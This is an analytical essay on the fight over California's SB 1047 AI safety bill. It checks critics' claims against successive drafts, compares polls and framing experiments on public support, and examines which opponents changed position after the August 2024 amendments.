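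The argument about open-source AI depends on whether the shutdown duty extends to copies that other people have downloaded. A developer cannot switch those copies off, so a duty that included them would in effect ban open release of the models the bill covered.

The February text applied the duty to all copies in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It defined a person as almost any individual or private organization, so a literal reading could have included copies that strangers had downloaded. Brookings describes the versions before 20 June as unambiguously limited to models that the developer controlled, but the February wording was not that clear.

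By 5 June Wiener had narrowed the duty to copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. He had also excluded models released under licences available to anyone without negotiation, as open-source licences normally are. The Chamber of Commerce found this exclusion needlessly hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced the whole definition with a shorter one. The committee was trying to reassure open-source developers, but the change removed their clearest protection. The new version covered "a covered model" and, separately, derivatives "controlled by a developer", without limiting the first item to models under the developer's control.

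After this change, Fei-Fei Li claimed that the duty would kill open-source AI. Wiener wrote in July that the amendments had made the limit "crystal clear", but the text was less clear than his intention. In August, Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the limit to models under the developer's control applied only to derivatives. Because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, a court might well have exempted downloaded copies. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model worth more than $100 million would not want to rely on a court reading it that way.

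The final text limits the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer". Open-source critics needed to hear about this change more than any other, but Calvin left it out of the overview of the August amendments, even though the overview has a section on open source. The claim that the duty banned open release was arguable from 20 June and became false once the August change took effect.

Responsibility for modified models was a separate problem for open-source developers. Brookings notes that under the 16 May version, the original developer would have remained liable for a model however much someone else altered it. By 5 June, the bill transferred responsibility to anyone whose fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing spent on the original training. On 20 June, the committee changed the threshold to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations.

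The committee admitted that this threshold was still high. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone else could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the computing that would make them responsible for it. The committee supported the bill but, like some of the bill's critics, read it as requiring a guarantee. It wrote that the original developer was "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the model up to the threshold, and doubted that this was possible.

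The August amendments limited liability to harms that the developer's model had "materially enabled". If a malicious user could have done the same damage without the model, the developer would not be responsible. But the developer could still be responsible for what others did with cheaply modified versions of its model if it had not taken reasonable care. Brookings reports that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless. The prediction that the bill would discourage some open releases was therefore plausible, although ordinary negligence law might have discouraged the same ones.

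### "Startups and academics are covered"

Ball said in February that the bill reached startups. That was out of date by 5 June, when the bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. After 20 June, Li still said the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them predict every use of their models, though very few such people spend $100 million on a single training run.

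Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument, which was partly right. The firm pointed out that the $100 million minimum did not apply to fine-tuning. Under the version of the bill at the time, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, however much it had paid. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would cost about $30 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. From 2027 the regulator could also have lowered the operations threshold for fine-tuning, and the bill set no minimum cost to limit this. Wiener's statement that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million did not account for fine-tuning.

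Other parts of the firm's argument are inconsistent with the bill's text. The firm wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but since 20 June the bill had defined a developer as someone who trained a model, or fine-tuned one, above the thresholds. The firm also warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. Those figures were for whole training runs, while the threshold applied only to further training of a model already covered. To show that startups routinely exceeded $100 million, the firm noted that many had raised more than that from investors, but the bill's threshold concerned spending on computing for one model.

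In August Wiener amended the bill so that fine-tuning a model created duties only if it cost at least $10 million, a threshold no agency could change. After that, the claim that ordinary startups had duties under the bill was plainly false. A few startups rich enough to build frontier models would have been covered, as Wiener intended.

The bill contained no general exemption for academics, but it would have covered them only if their spending exceeded its thresholds. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, gave the best reason for concern, telling Goldman that coalitions of researchers and philanthropic organizations also train large models. The bill's definition of a person included groups "acting in concert", so it could have covered such a coalition if the project was expensive enough. The bill was more likely to affect most academics indirectly, if large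 companies stopped publishing models that researchers use. The two sides reasonably disagreed about how often that would happen.

### "A new agency would control AI development"

The most extreme version of this claim, which Brookings quotes without naming its author, was that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for doing AI research. The bill gave the Division no such powers. The Division would review certificates, publish guidance and advise the Attorney General, the only official who could take a developer to court. Developers did not need a licence or other permission to begin training.

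But the Division was stronger in February than its defenders later suggested. The original text told developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Division, so officials could have added detailed duties without a new law. In June the committee changed this to require developers only to consider the guidance. It also gave the Division power to change the computing thresholds starting in 2027 and to accredit auditors. Starting in 2028, developers would need a certificate from one of these auditors before releasing a model. The committee acknowledged that this allowed the Division to decide who was covered and how strictly to enforce compliance, and created a five-member board to supervise it.

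Daniel Jeffries, who runs the AI startup Kentaurus AI, objected in July to "a small unelected board" that could move the threshold up or down. He was right that the board could do this, but wrong that the rules could change overnight, since the first changes were more than two years away. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill put no guardrails on the process, but the June text required the Division to follow scientific developments and accepted standards and to consider comments from industry and open-source developers. It also did not let the Division change the $100 million minimum.

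Wiener removed the Division from the bill in August. Its power to set thresholds, issue guidance and regulate auditors passed to the existing Government Operations Agency. The board, enlarged to nine members, would have to approve the agency's rules. *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed defence of the amended bill by the blogger thezvi, treated the worry about overregulation as settled. That seems premature, because the agency could still change the computing thresholds every year, and its rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance. "Control" was an exaggeration in every version, but the critics were right that officials would keep some power to change which models the law covered.

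### What the August amendments gave Andreessen Horowitz

The letter of 2 August is the fullest statement of the critics' case. It has seven headings and came less than two weeks before the main amendments.

| Objection in the letter | What changed in August | Addressed? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Shifting thresholds burden startups | Fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuning; officials can still change the computing thresholds | Partly |
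| B. Perjury penalties deter developers | Penalties removed | Yes |
| C. The bill creates new civil liability | Penalties for unsafe development require harm or an imminent threat; audits, damages and court orders remain | Partly |
| D. The bill will hurt California's economy | Nothing directly | No |
| E. The bill is vague | "Reasonable care" and a list of factors; the broad definition of AI is unchanged | Partly |
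| F. The kill switch is too burdensome | Limited to models the developer controls, but developers must still have it before training | Mostly |
| G. The bill favours closed models | Open-source advisory committee abolished; original developers still answer for cheap modifications | Partly |

Wiener met one objection in full and most of another. He also addressed some smaller complaints within the broader objections. For example, the firm feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety plans through public records requests, and the final text exempted the plans from those requests. But it also required developers to publish redacted versions, which some companies might have found just as unwelcome.

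The letter also raised constitutional objections that the amendments did not address. Wiener had told the firms that the bill applied to developers doing business in California, wherever they were based. The firm replied that the bill did not require a developer to be doing business in California, and the definition of a developer in the final text does not require it either.

With so much of what it objected to still in the bill, the firm's continued opposition would not be evidence of lock-in. Its lawyers cited current section numbers and mostly argued about provisions that were still there. But the letter proposed no alternative wording, although Wiener had asked both firms for detailed suggestions a month earlier. This could mean that the firm was not looking for a compromise. It could also follow from the firm's more basic objection, which none of the August amendments could have met,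 that the law should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating how developers build models.

### How often outdated claims came back

Li's remark about budding coders is the clearest case of a claim repeated after the bill had changed. The bill's open-ended coverage, which would have supported the claim, was gone by 5 June, and Li spoke after 20 June. The remark is a weaker example of lock-in than it looks, because it doesn't show whether Li knew about the $100 million minimum or would have supported the bill without this concern.

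Most of the other false statements do not fit the pattern. Y Combinator's jail claim misdescribed a provision that was still in the bill. The firm's error about people who modify models "in any way" came from misreading the current text, not from remembering an old one. One test would be whether critics kept warning about jail after Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, but the list of misrepresentations that Brookings published six weeks later gives no dated example of this.

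The blogger thezvi, who strongly supported the bill, wrote that many of the loudest objections concerned provisions that were never in it or that Wiener had already removed, and accused Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and others of knowingly spreading false information. The post gives no count of these objections. It mentions an informal survey, conducted by someone else, in which only about 25% of people were confident that officials could not lower the $100 million threshold. Officials could not in fact lower it. The post does not identify the respondents or give their number, and people who were unsure about the threshold did not necessarily oppose the bill because of it. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often critics repeated outdated claims about SB 1047.

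## How much wording moves public support for AI rules

Two polls of Californians, taken four days apart in August 2024, had opposite results on SB 1047. In the first, 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it; in the second, 28% supported it and 46% opposed it. The bill's text did not change between the polls, but the pollsters described it very differently. The polls are therefore an accidental, flawed test of how far a hostile description can move public opinion.

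### Four polls on one bill

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran the first of these polls and two others that year. It had an interest in finding high support, since by its own account it wants "to both gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July. Respondents read that companies building advanced AI would have to test it for safety, and would be liable for "catastrophic harm" if they had failed to take proper precautions. They also read the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the opponents' argument that the bill would harm innovation, push companies out of California and "hit small AI developers and open source developers hardest". After reading both arguments, 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

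The question was not perfectly balanced, and it also had opponents accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have put some people off. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicized the result two weeks later. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, a press release on the survey of 4 and 5 August, then reported the figures of 65% and 25%.

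The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the poll with the opposite result. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August, and its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), includes the question's wording. Respondents read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that "small startup companies" might face "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive investment and jobs out of California. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of safety. Just before it, respondents read an estimate that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

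AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, responded to critics of the earlier polling by writing new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. They surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September, while the amended bill awaited Newsom's decision. The main question, quoted in the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, listed the bill's safety protocols, audits, new state board and civil lawsuits. It included the opponents' argument that the bill "could cause centralization of power within the AI industry" by harming open-source AI, and the supporters' argument, which again cited cyberattacks and biological weapons. In response, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

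| Poll (2024) | Who had an interest | For | Against | For, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AIPI, which favours regulation | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 65% | 25% | 72% |
| 9–12 August | Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI and Ball, one from each side | 62% | 25% | 71% |

Supporters could also raise the number. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a national YouGov poll that same September. The wording in the group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) emphasized AI systems that might shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, and the "reasonable safeguards" that companies would have to add. According to the group's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), 80% of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign the bill.

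Some of the wording misdescribed the bill rather than just emphasizing parts of it. By August the bill did not cover small startups, and "orders from state bureaucrats" described the February text better than the August one. AIPI's July question contained a smaller error that favored the bill. Like Wiener's letter the week before, it implied that developers would be liable only after a catastrophe.

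### Why the gap between polls is weak evidence

In a randomised comparison, chance would decide which description each person read, so any difference too large to be luck would come from the description. The 2024 polls differed in their samples and dates as well as their descriptions, and only Bold Decision's respondents had just read about 11 million jobs. Sponsors can also choose which polls to publicize, so there may have been others with results that suited them less.

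The answer options also differed, but this probably explains little here. Bold Decision let people say they were neutral, and 26% did, while AIPI's July poll let them say they were not sure, and 22% did. People mostly moved from support to opposition. A middle option can matter, though. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 37% of people chose it in a recent Pew survey on AI.

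Sampling error doesn't explain the gap either. The margins of error were between 3 and 5 points, and support in the Bold Decision poll was at least 31 points lower than in any of the others. Wording is very likely the main cause, but the comparison doesn't show which phrase was responsible. The warning about small companies seems unlikely to have caused the gap alone, because the July question contained a similar warning, as well as the one about companies leaving the state. It may matter more that respondents in July also read a reason for having the bill. If so, the hostile frame lowered support mainly because respondents saw no opposing frame, which is rare in a real campaign.

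### What the polls can show about lock-in

Critics had been attacking SB 1047 for seven months by the time of the September poll, but respondents still supported it by more than two to one when asked a balanced question that a leading critic had helped to write. If the critics' early description had permanently turned the public against the bill, most respondents should have opposed it, or they should at least have been closely divided.

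The August amendments did not visibly change public support either. It was 65% shortly before them and 62% a month after, well within the margins of error. Few voters seem to have wanted the bill softened, and Wiener's concessions responded much more to companies and their allies than to voters. In July, 14% called the bill too aggressive, 60% thought it about right and 25% wanted it to go further. In the early August poll, 55% said the bill should stay as it was and 23% wanted it less strict, although the poll's argument for keeping it included the rather leading phrase "safety first approach".

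This evidence has a large gap, however, because none of the pollsters reported how many respondents had heard of SB 1047. In Bold Decision's poll, 87% said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about AI in general, but they may not have known about the bill. In the July poll, 22% were unsure whether they supported the bill they had just read about, while 38% were unsure how their legislators should vote and 34% were unsure whether Newsom should sign it. This difference would make sense if many people were forming an opinion on the spot, though some may just have been reluctant to tell politicians what to do.

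Early claims about a bill can't have a lasting effect on people who never heard them. The polls are therefore evidence against the idea that the "strangling innovation" frame had turned Californians at large against the bill, but they don't show whether the frame persisted among people who had followed the dispute. Before describing the bill, pollsters could easily have asked respondents what they had heard about it, then compared support between those who had heard the early claims and those who hadn't.

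The September poll also contains suggestive evidence about elite cues. A later question named people on both sides. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Critics included two prominent Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, along with startups and investors who warned of "burdensome regulations". On this question, 48% sided with the bill's supporters and 33% with its critics, which cut the supporters' lead from 37 points to 15. The supporting share fell by 18 points among Democrats, 13 among independents and 6 among Republicans. Democrats may have been following Pelosi and Breed. But respondents were choosing which camp they agreed with, not whether they supported the bill, and the same question included the startups' argument, so the names may explain only part of the drop.

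### Randomised experiments on AI

In experiments, changing how AI is described shifted support for rules by much less than the gap between the California polls.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an early test published in 2021, compared a one-sentence "social progress" frame, in which AI improves lives, with a one-sentence "Pandora's box" frame, in which it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 58% among participants who read no frame, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, and 55% among those who read the frightening one. Some participants also saw images of menacing film robots beside the text, but these made no difference.

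Longer texts shift opinion more. In a study published in Science Communication in 2025, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans in May 2024 to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a matching one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article on risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative than the definition alone, and the article on benefits made them 0.40 points more positive. Support for federal regulation moved less, rising 0.21 points after the article on risks and not falling significantly after the article on benefits. These estimates may be biased because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not apply this rule to the group that read only the definition, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read.

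Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject in a study of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut the energy use of buildings, others read that its electricity demand could rival that of whole countries, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated several statements from -100 to 100. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points, and the positive text raised them by 20.5. The effects on support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies were smaller. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points from the control group's average of about 42, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2.

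Neither of those last two effects is well established. The researchers had predicted the direction of each and used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. The effect of the positive text still missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.069). The effect of the negative text met it (p = 0.027), but would have narrowly missed it in a standard two-sided test. Crediting the text to a scientist or to a news outlet made little difference.

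The two experiments can be compared by expressing each effect as a share of the full answer scale. The negative texts moved beliefs about AI by 13% to 15% of the scale, but support for regulation by only about 3%. People can apparently become much more worried or hopeful about AI without changing their minds much about whether the government should regulate it. The pessimistic texts may have had little room to raise support for regulation because it was already high, but that wouldn't explain why the optimistic texts did so little to lower it.

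These experiments only loosely resemble the dispute over SB 1047, because participants read good or bad news about AI rather than claims that a particular rule would ruin startups. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) addressed the argument about innovation more directly in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which of each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Because the features were combined at random, a consistent preference for proposals with one feature shows the effect of that feature.

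Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That effect was roughly four times as large as that of either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China (p = 0.072). It was also weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs, who probably make up most of the lobbyists and officials who argue about AI bills. Left-right ideology made no difference. Many people still chose innovation, even though the experiment presented it only as a goal of regulation, while opponents of SB 1047 claimed that regulation would destroy it.

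None of these experiments measured whether the effects lasted. Participants answered right after reading, and Brodeur and colleagues left durability to future research. Lundgren and Tallberg list surveying people on only one date as a limitation. The more recent *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measures attitudes before and after participants read a packet of articles, which gives a cleaner estimate of change but still covers only one reading session. The lack of follow-up is the most serious omission for lock-in, because an effect that fades within a week could not explain opposition that lasts for months.

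### Where opinion stands in 2026

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely US voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Support was lowest for government testing of models for national security risks, after critics had warned that it could "slow down American AI development". It was highest when the choice was between mandatory safeguards and no regulation.

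The 19-point range doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the eight questions described different policies. The report refers to split-sample experiments, in which random groups see different versions of a question. But everyone probably answered all eight questions, because the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) marks questions that only some people answered, and none of these are marked. The report also says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection. The question behind the 78% doesn't seem to do this, since it offered no argument that safeguards would slow innovation.

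Support for a proposal also depends on the alternative people are offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% after a similar switch. Changing the alternative can apparently shift support more than adding a sentence of argument, so a bill's sponsor should expect a different level of support when the alternative is a milder bill rather than the status quo.

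AIPI recruited these respondents from opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked people it had recruited at random, only 3% did. The five surveys Roser includes all used random recruitment, and in each of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question. When Pew asked about concern and excitement, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about harm and good, 55% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

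Another survey that recruited people at random had a similar result. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. Worrying about the pace is not the same as supporting a specific law, but the poll also asked what the government should prioritise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

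People can rank goals this way without choosing between them, so polls that pose the trade-off directly are more useful. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters that April. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean ceding the lead in AI to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although the margin was smaller than among Democrats. In a similar survey in March 2025, a majority also preferred stricter rules, even if they made American companies somewhat less competitive.

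Competition with China may still be one of the more effective arguments against regulation. In AIPI's June poll, after reading that "adversaries like China" might carry on without restrictions, 55% of respondents supported shared international safety standards and 26% opposed them. Support was lower than for any of the eight forms of federal oversight, and Republicans were split 49% to 33%. Some of the difference surely reflects existing distrust of international agreements rather than the wording about China.

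Although these majorities are steady, few voters care enough about AI to reward a bill's sponsor. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a national poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and only 6% named it among their top two issues. Similarly, in AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47% of Californians said their state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote.

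## Who changed position after SB 1047 was amended, and who did not

Many voters probably formed their opinion of SB 1047 while reading a pollster's description of it, so they had no earlier position to defend. Companies, trade groups and politicians, however, had already taken positions in public letters and would have lost something by changing sides.

### Why organisations rarely change their argument

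An organisation that has warned its members about a bill has to explain why the danger has passed if it drops its opposition. It has also agreed on a message with its coalition partners, so it can't easily soften that message alone. Allies who trusted its judgement instead of reading the bill have little reason to reconsider until it does. News coverage may not prompt it to reconsider either, because a deleted clause is less newsworthy than the prospect of founders going to jail.

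Some of these pressures appear in a large study of Washington lobbying. In *Washington*, Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) drew lobbying organisations at random from official filings and asked a lobbyist at each about the issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues. They also interviewed opponents and officials, 315 people in all, and phoned one participant per issue 18 to 24 months later to ask whether the main arguments had changed. The issues involved 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, according to the Cato Institute's review of the resulting book.

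A new frame emerged on only 4 of the 98 issues, or 5% of the 85 that were still active. On three of the four, the new frame joined the existing arguments without displacing them. The framing changed completely only on an old telephone tax, after a weak economy made legislators unwilling to give up the $5 billion a year it raised. Yet policy changed on 30% of the issues in the first two years and on 40% within four. If that pattern holds for AI, critics who make the same argument before and after an amendment are behaving as lobbyists normally do.

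Berry and colleagues explain this partly by what an organisation would lose by changing its argument. It has hired staff and commissioned research to support the old one, and a lobbyist who returns to a legislator's office a few months later with a different one loses credibility. Opponents will also fight any attempt to redefine the issue. The researchers drew these explanations from their interviews and did not test them separately.

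Their study is limited evidence here because it tracked how people argued about an issue, and an organisation can switch sides without changing the terms of the debate. Most of the issues were already well advanced, so they could not study how the first frame took hold, the stage that matters most for lock-in. Two years is also too short to detect slow change. They give the example of capital punishment, where wrongful convictions came to dominate news coverage over many years.

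The Los Angeles Times presented the August amendments to SB 1047 as a concession in its headline, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported in its headline that the changes had failed to satisfy critics, so its readers learned of the amendments and their rejection at the same time.

### Anthropic, and the critics who named what remained

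On 23 July, Anthropic sent Buffy Wicks, a member of the state Assembly, a list of changes that could win its support. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of policing their precautions beforehand. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, although it wasn't certain. The changes had also greatly reduced its concerns about innovation.

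Anthropic still objected to provisions left in the amended bill that let the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm occurred and let a state agency set binding requirements for auditors. It also objected to customer checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

Wiener met many of Anthropic's requests, and the company moved from "support if amended" to cautious approval, which is roughly how an organisation with a substantive objection should behave. But Anthropic was an easy case. It had offered its support in exchange for changes, so approving of the amended bill did not require a reversal. It also already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill would require, which made compliance cheaper than it would be for a company starting from nothing.

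Anthropic also wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because the bill's proponents "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". It warned that people might come to associate rules against catastrophic risk with illogical or burdensome ones. This is close to a claim about first impressions, but Anthropic blamed the early drafts more than the critics' description of them. That explanation also suited Anthropic because it was asking for lighter rules.

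Dean Ball had hoped for the same compromise. Writing in Hyperdimensional after the amendments, he called Anthropic's July proposals sensible. He read them as making a developer's liability after a disaster depend largely on how its safety plan compared with those of its peers. The final text made the plan only one of several factors a court could consider, and Ball feared that developers would in practice be liable however careful they had been. His list of criticisms began with the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had just removed from the bill, but he explained that its main functions had survived elsewhere. He was therefore objecting to the amended text, and he had identified a change that would have met part of his objection.

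Eight industry and policy groups went further in accepting that the bill had improved. In a joint letter published by one of them, NetChoice (2024), they acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments "in good faith". Their main objection was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and no amendment had changed that. They had evidently read the new version, because they pointed out that the average cloud computing prices it used to measure training cost are hard to establish when large customers negotiate private discounts. They also objected that the amendments had reduced a planned public computing cluster to a feasibility study.

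Open-source advocates also continued to object. The AI Alliance, whose members promote open AI development, said its concerns from May remained, including that startups would lose access to advanced models. It was predicting that large developers would stop releasing those models, so excluding startups from the bill's duties did not address the concern. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities or open-source developers. He was too dismissive, since Wiener had narrowed the shutdown duty and limited responsibility for fine-tuning, but the original developer could still be liable for a cheaply modified model.

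The amendments also lost Wiener some goodwill. Eleveld and Jaisimha's *California SB 1047* (2024) says their group, the Transparency Coalition, had considered the February bill fair-minded, although it lacked rules on training data. By 23 August they thought the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". A sponsor who softens a bill can therefore lose supporters even when the changes don't win over opponents.

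### Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li

Andreessen Horowitz barely acknowledged the concessions. Within days of the amendments, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, wrote on X that they were "window dressing" and did not address the real issues or criticisms, according to SC Media. Yet Wiener had removed the perjury penalty, one of the seven main headings in the firm's letter two weeks earlier, and had met most of the firm's objection to the shutdown duty. Casado may have thought these points were minor, in which case the firm had exaggerated their importance in its letter. He named no provision, so he was not repeating an outdated claim, but his comment suggests that no amendment of this size would have changed the firm's position.

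The firm had also invested heavily in defeating the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that it had launched a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The site gave voters a form letter to send to their representatives. Launching a site with that address makes it hard to endorse an amended bill later, which illustrates the sunk costs that Berry and colleagues describe.

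Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a critical account published after the amendments, says the shutdown claim was still a crucial part of the campaign against the bill. If so, this would be the best evidence that organised opponents kept using an outdated claim, because the August text clearly limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled. However, the article gives no example from after 15 August. It also repeats Wiener's statement that the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down modified models outside their control, although the February wording was ambiguous.

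Meta's position is harder to compare over time. A week before the amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on innovation, particularly in open source. Meta then declined to discuss the new text with the Los Angeles Times. ThePrint later reported that Meta had told Wiener in a letter that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. ThePrint did not date the letter, and Meta could have made that prediction either before or after the amendments.

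Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li made their best-known claims before 15 August, so those claims are not evidence of how either responded to the August changes. Y Combinator's warning about jail was false when it was made, while Li's warning about the shutdown duty was arguable under the June wording. Lovely also reports that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's new company and that Li did not disclose this in her article against the bill. The investment gave her an interest in common with the firm, but she could have held the same view without it.

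The claim that the bill would hurt startups resurfaced after the amendments, though from a less prominent critic. Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, told SC Media that the bill "penalizes small players" and that this kind of regulation primarily targets smaller, younger entrepreneurs. By then the bill's spending thresholds excluded ordinary startups. Grace may have meant that small companies would suffer indirectly, but readers could not tell that from the remark.

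### How older criticisms outlived the amendments

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, changed her arguments against the bill as it was amended. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, released by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the bill required firms to follow voluntary guidance that did not yet exist. This objection was already out of date, because the guidance had stopped being binding in June. She also warned that "kill switches" would deter entrepreneurs from building products on a model that its developer could turn off.

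On 15 August, the day Wiener announced his amendments, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech reported that they called it "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. According to Lovely, their letter repeated the mistake about guidance.

Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Democrat who had signed the letter to Newsom, wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly about the amended text (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They attached a staff memo on the amendments, credited Wiener with "great improvements" and praised the new public reporting requirements. They no longer mentioned kill switches or claimed that developers had to follow guidance. They kept the objections that the amendments had not resolved, especially that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a law and that companies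 would stop releasing open models. They added the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government.

Lofgren's response looks more like updating than lock-in, because she dropped two criticisms that no longer applied to the amended bill and kept those that still did. It is less clear why she made the federal argument. She may have fallen back on it once some of her earlier points no longer applied, but she had worked on AI legislation in Congress for years and could easily have believed it all along.

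Other opponents kept citing the older letters. According to Lovely, Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, came out against the bill in a statement that cited Li and the House members. On 21 August, OpenAI (2024) cited Pelosi and the House members in a letter to Wiener, and quoted Lofgren's letter of 7 August on the risk that companies would leave California. OpenAI did not mention Lofgren's letter of 19 August, in which she acknowledged the improvements. The eight industry groups also quoted the House members, including their complaint that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". That complaint was stronger when the bill still required certificates under penalty of perjury.

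These citations show how elite cues can keep an old description of a bill in use even when nobody misreads the new text. Each organisation relied on the authority of someone who had already spoken, and the most quotable statements dated from before the amendments or from the day Wiener announced them. An ally who later softened a criticism would also have had to persuade everyone who had quoted it to use the newer version.

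OpenAI's own argument depended little on the bill's details. It wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, though OpenAI did object to giving enforcement powers to the Attorney General and the new Board of Frontier Models, so it knew the current text. It proposed no better wording because it did not want a state law on the subject, and changing the bill's content could not have met that objection.

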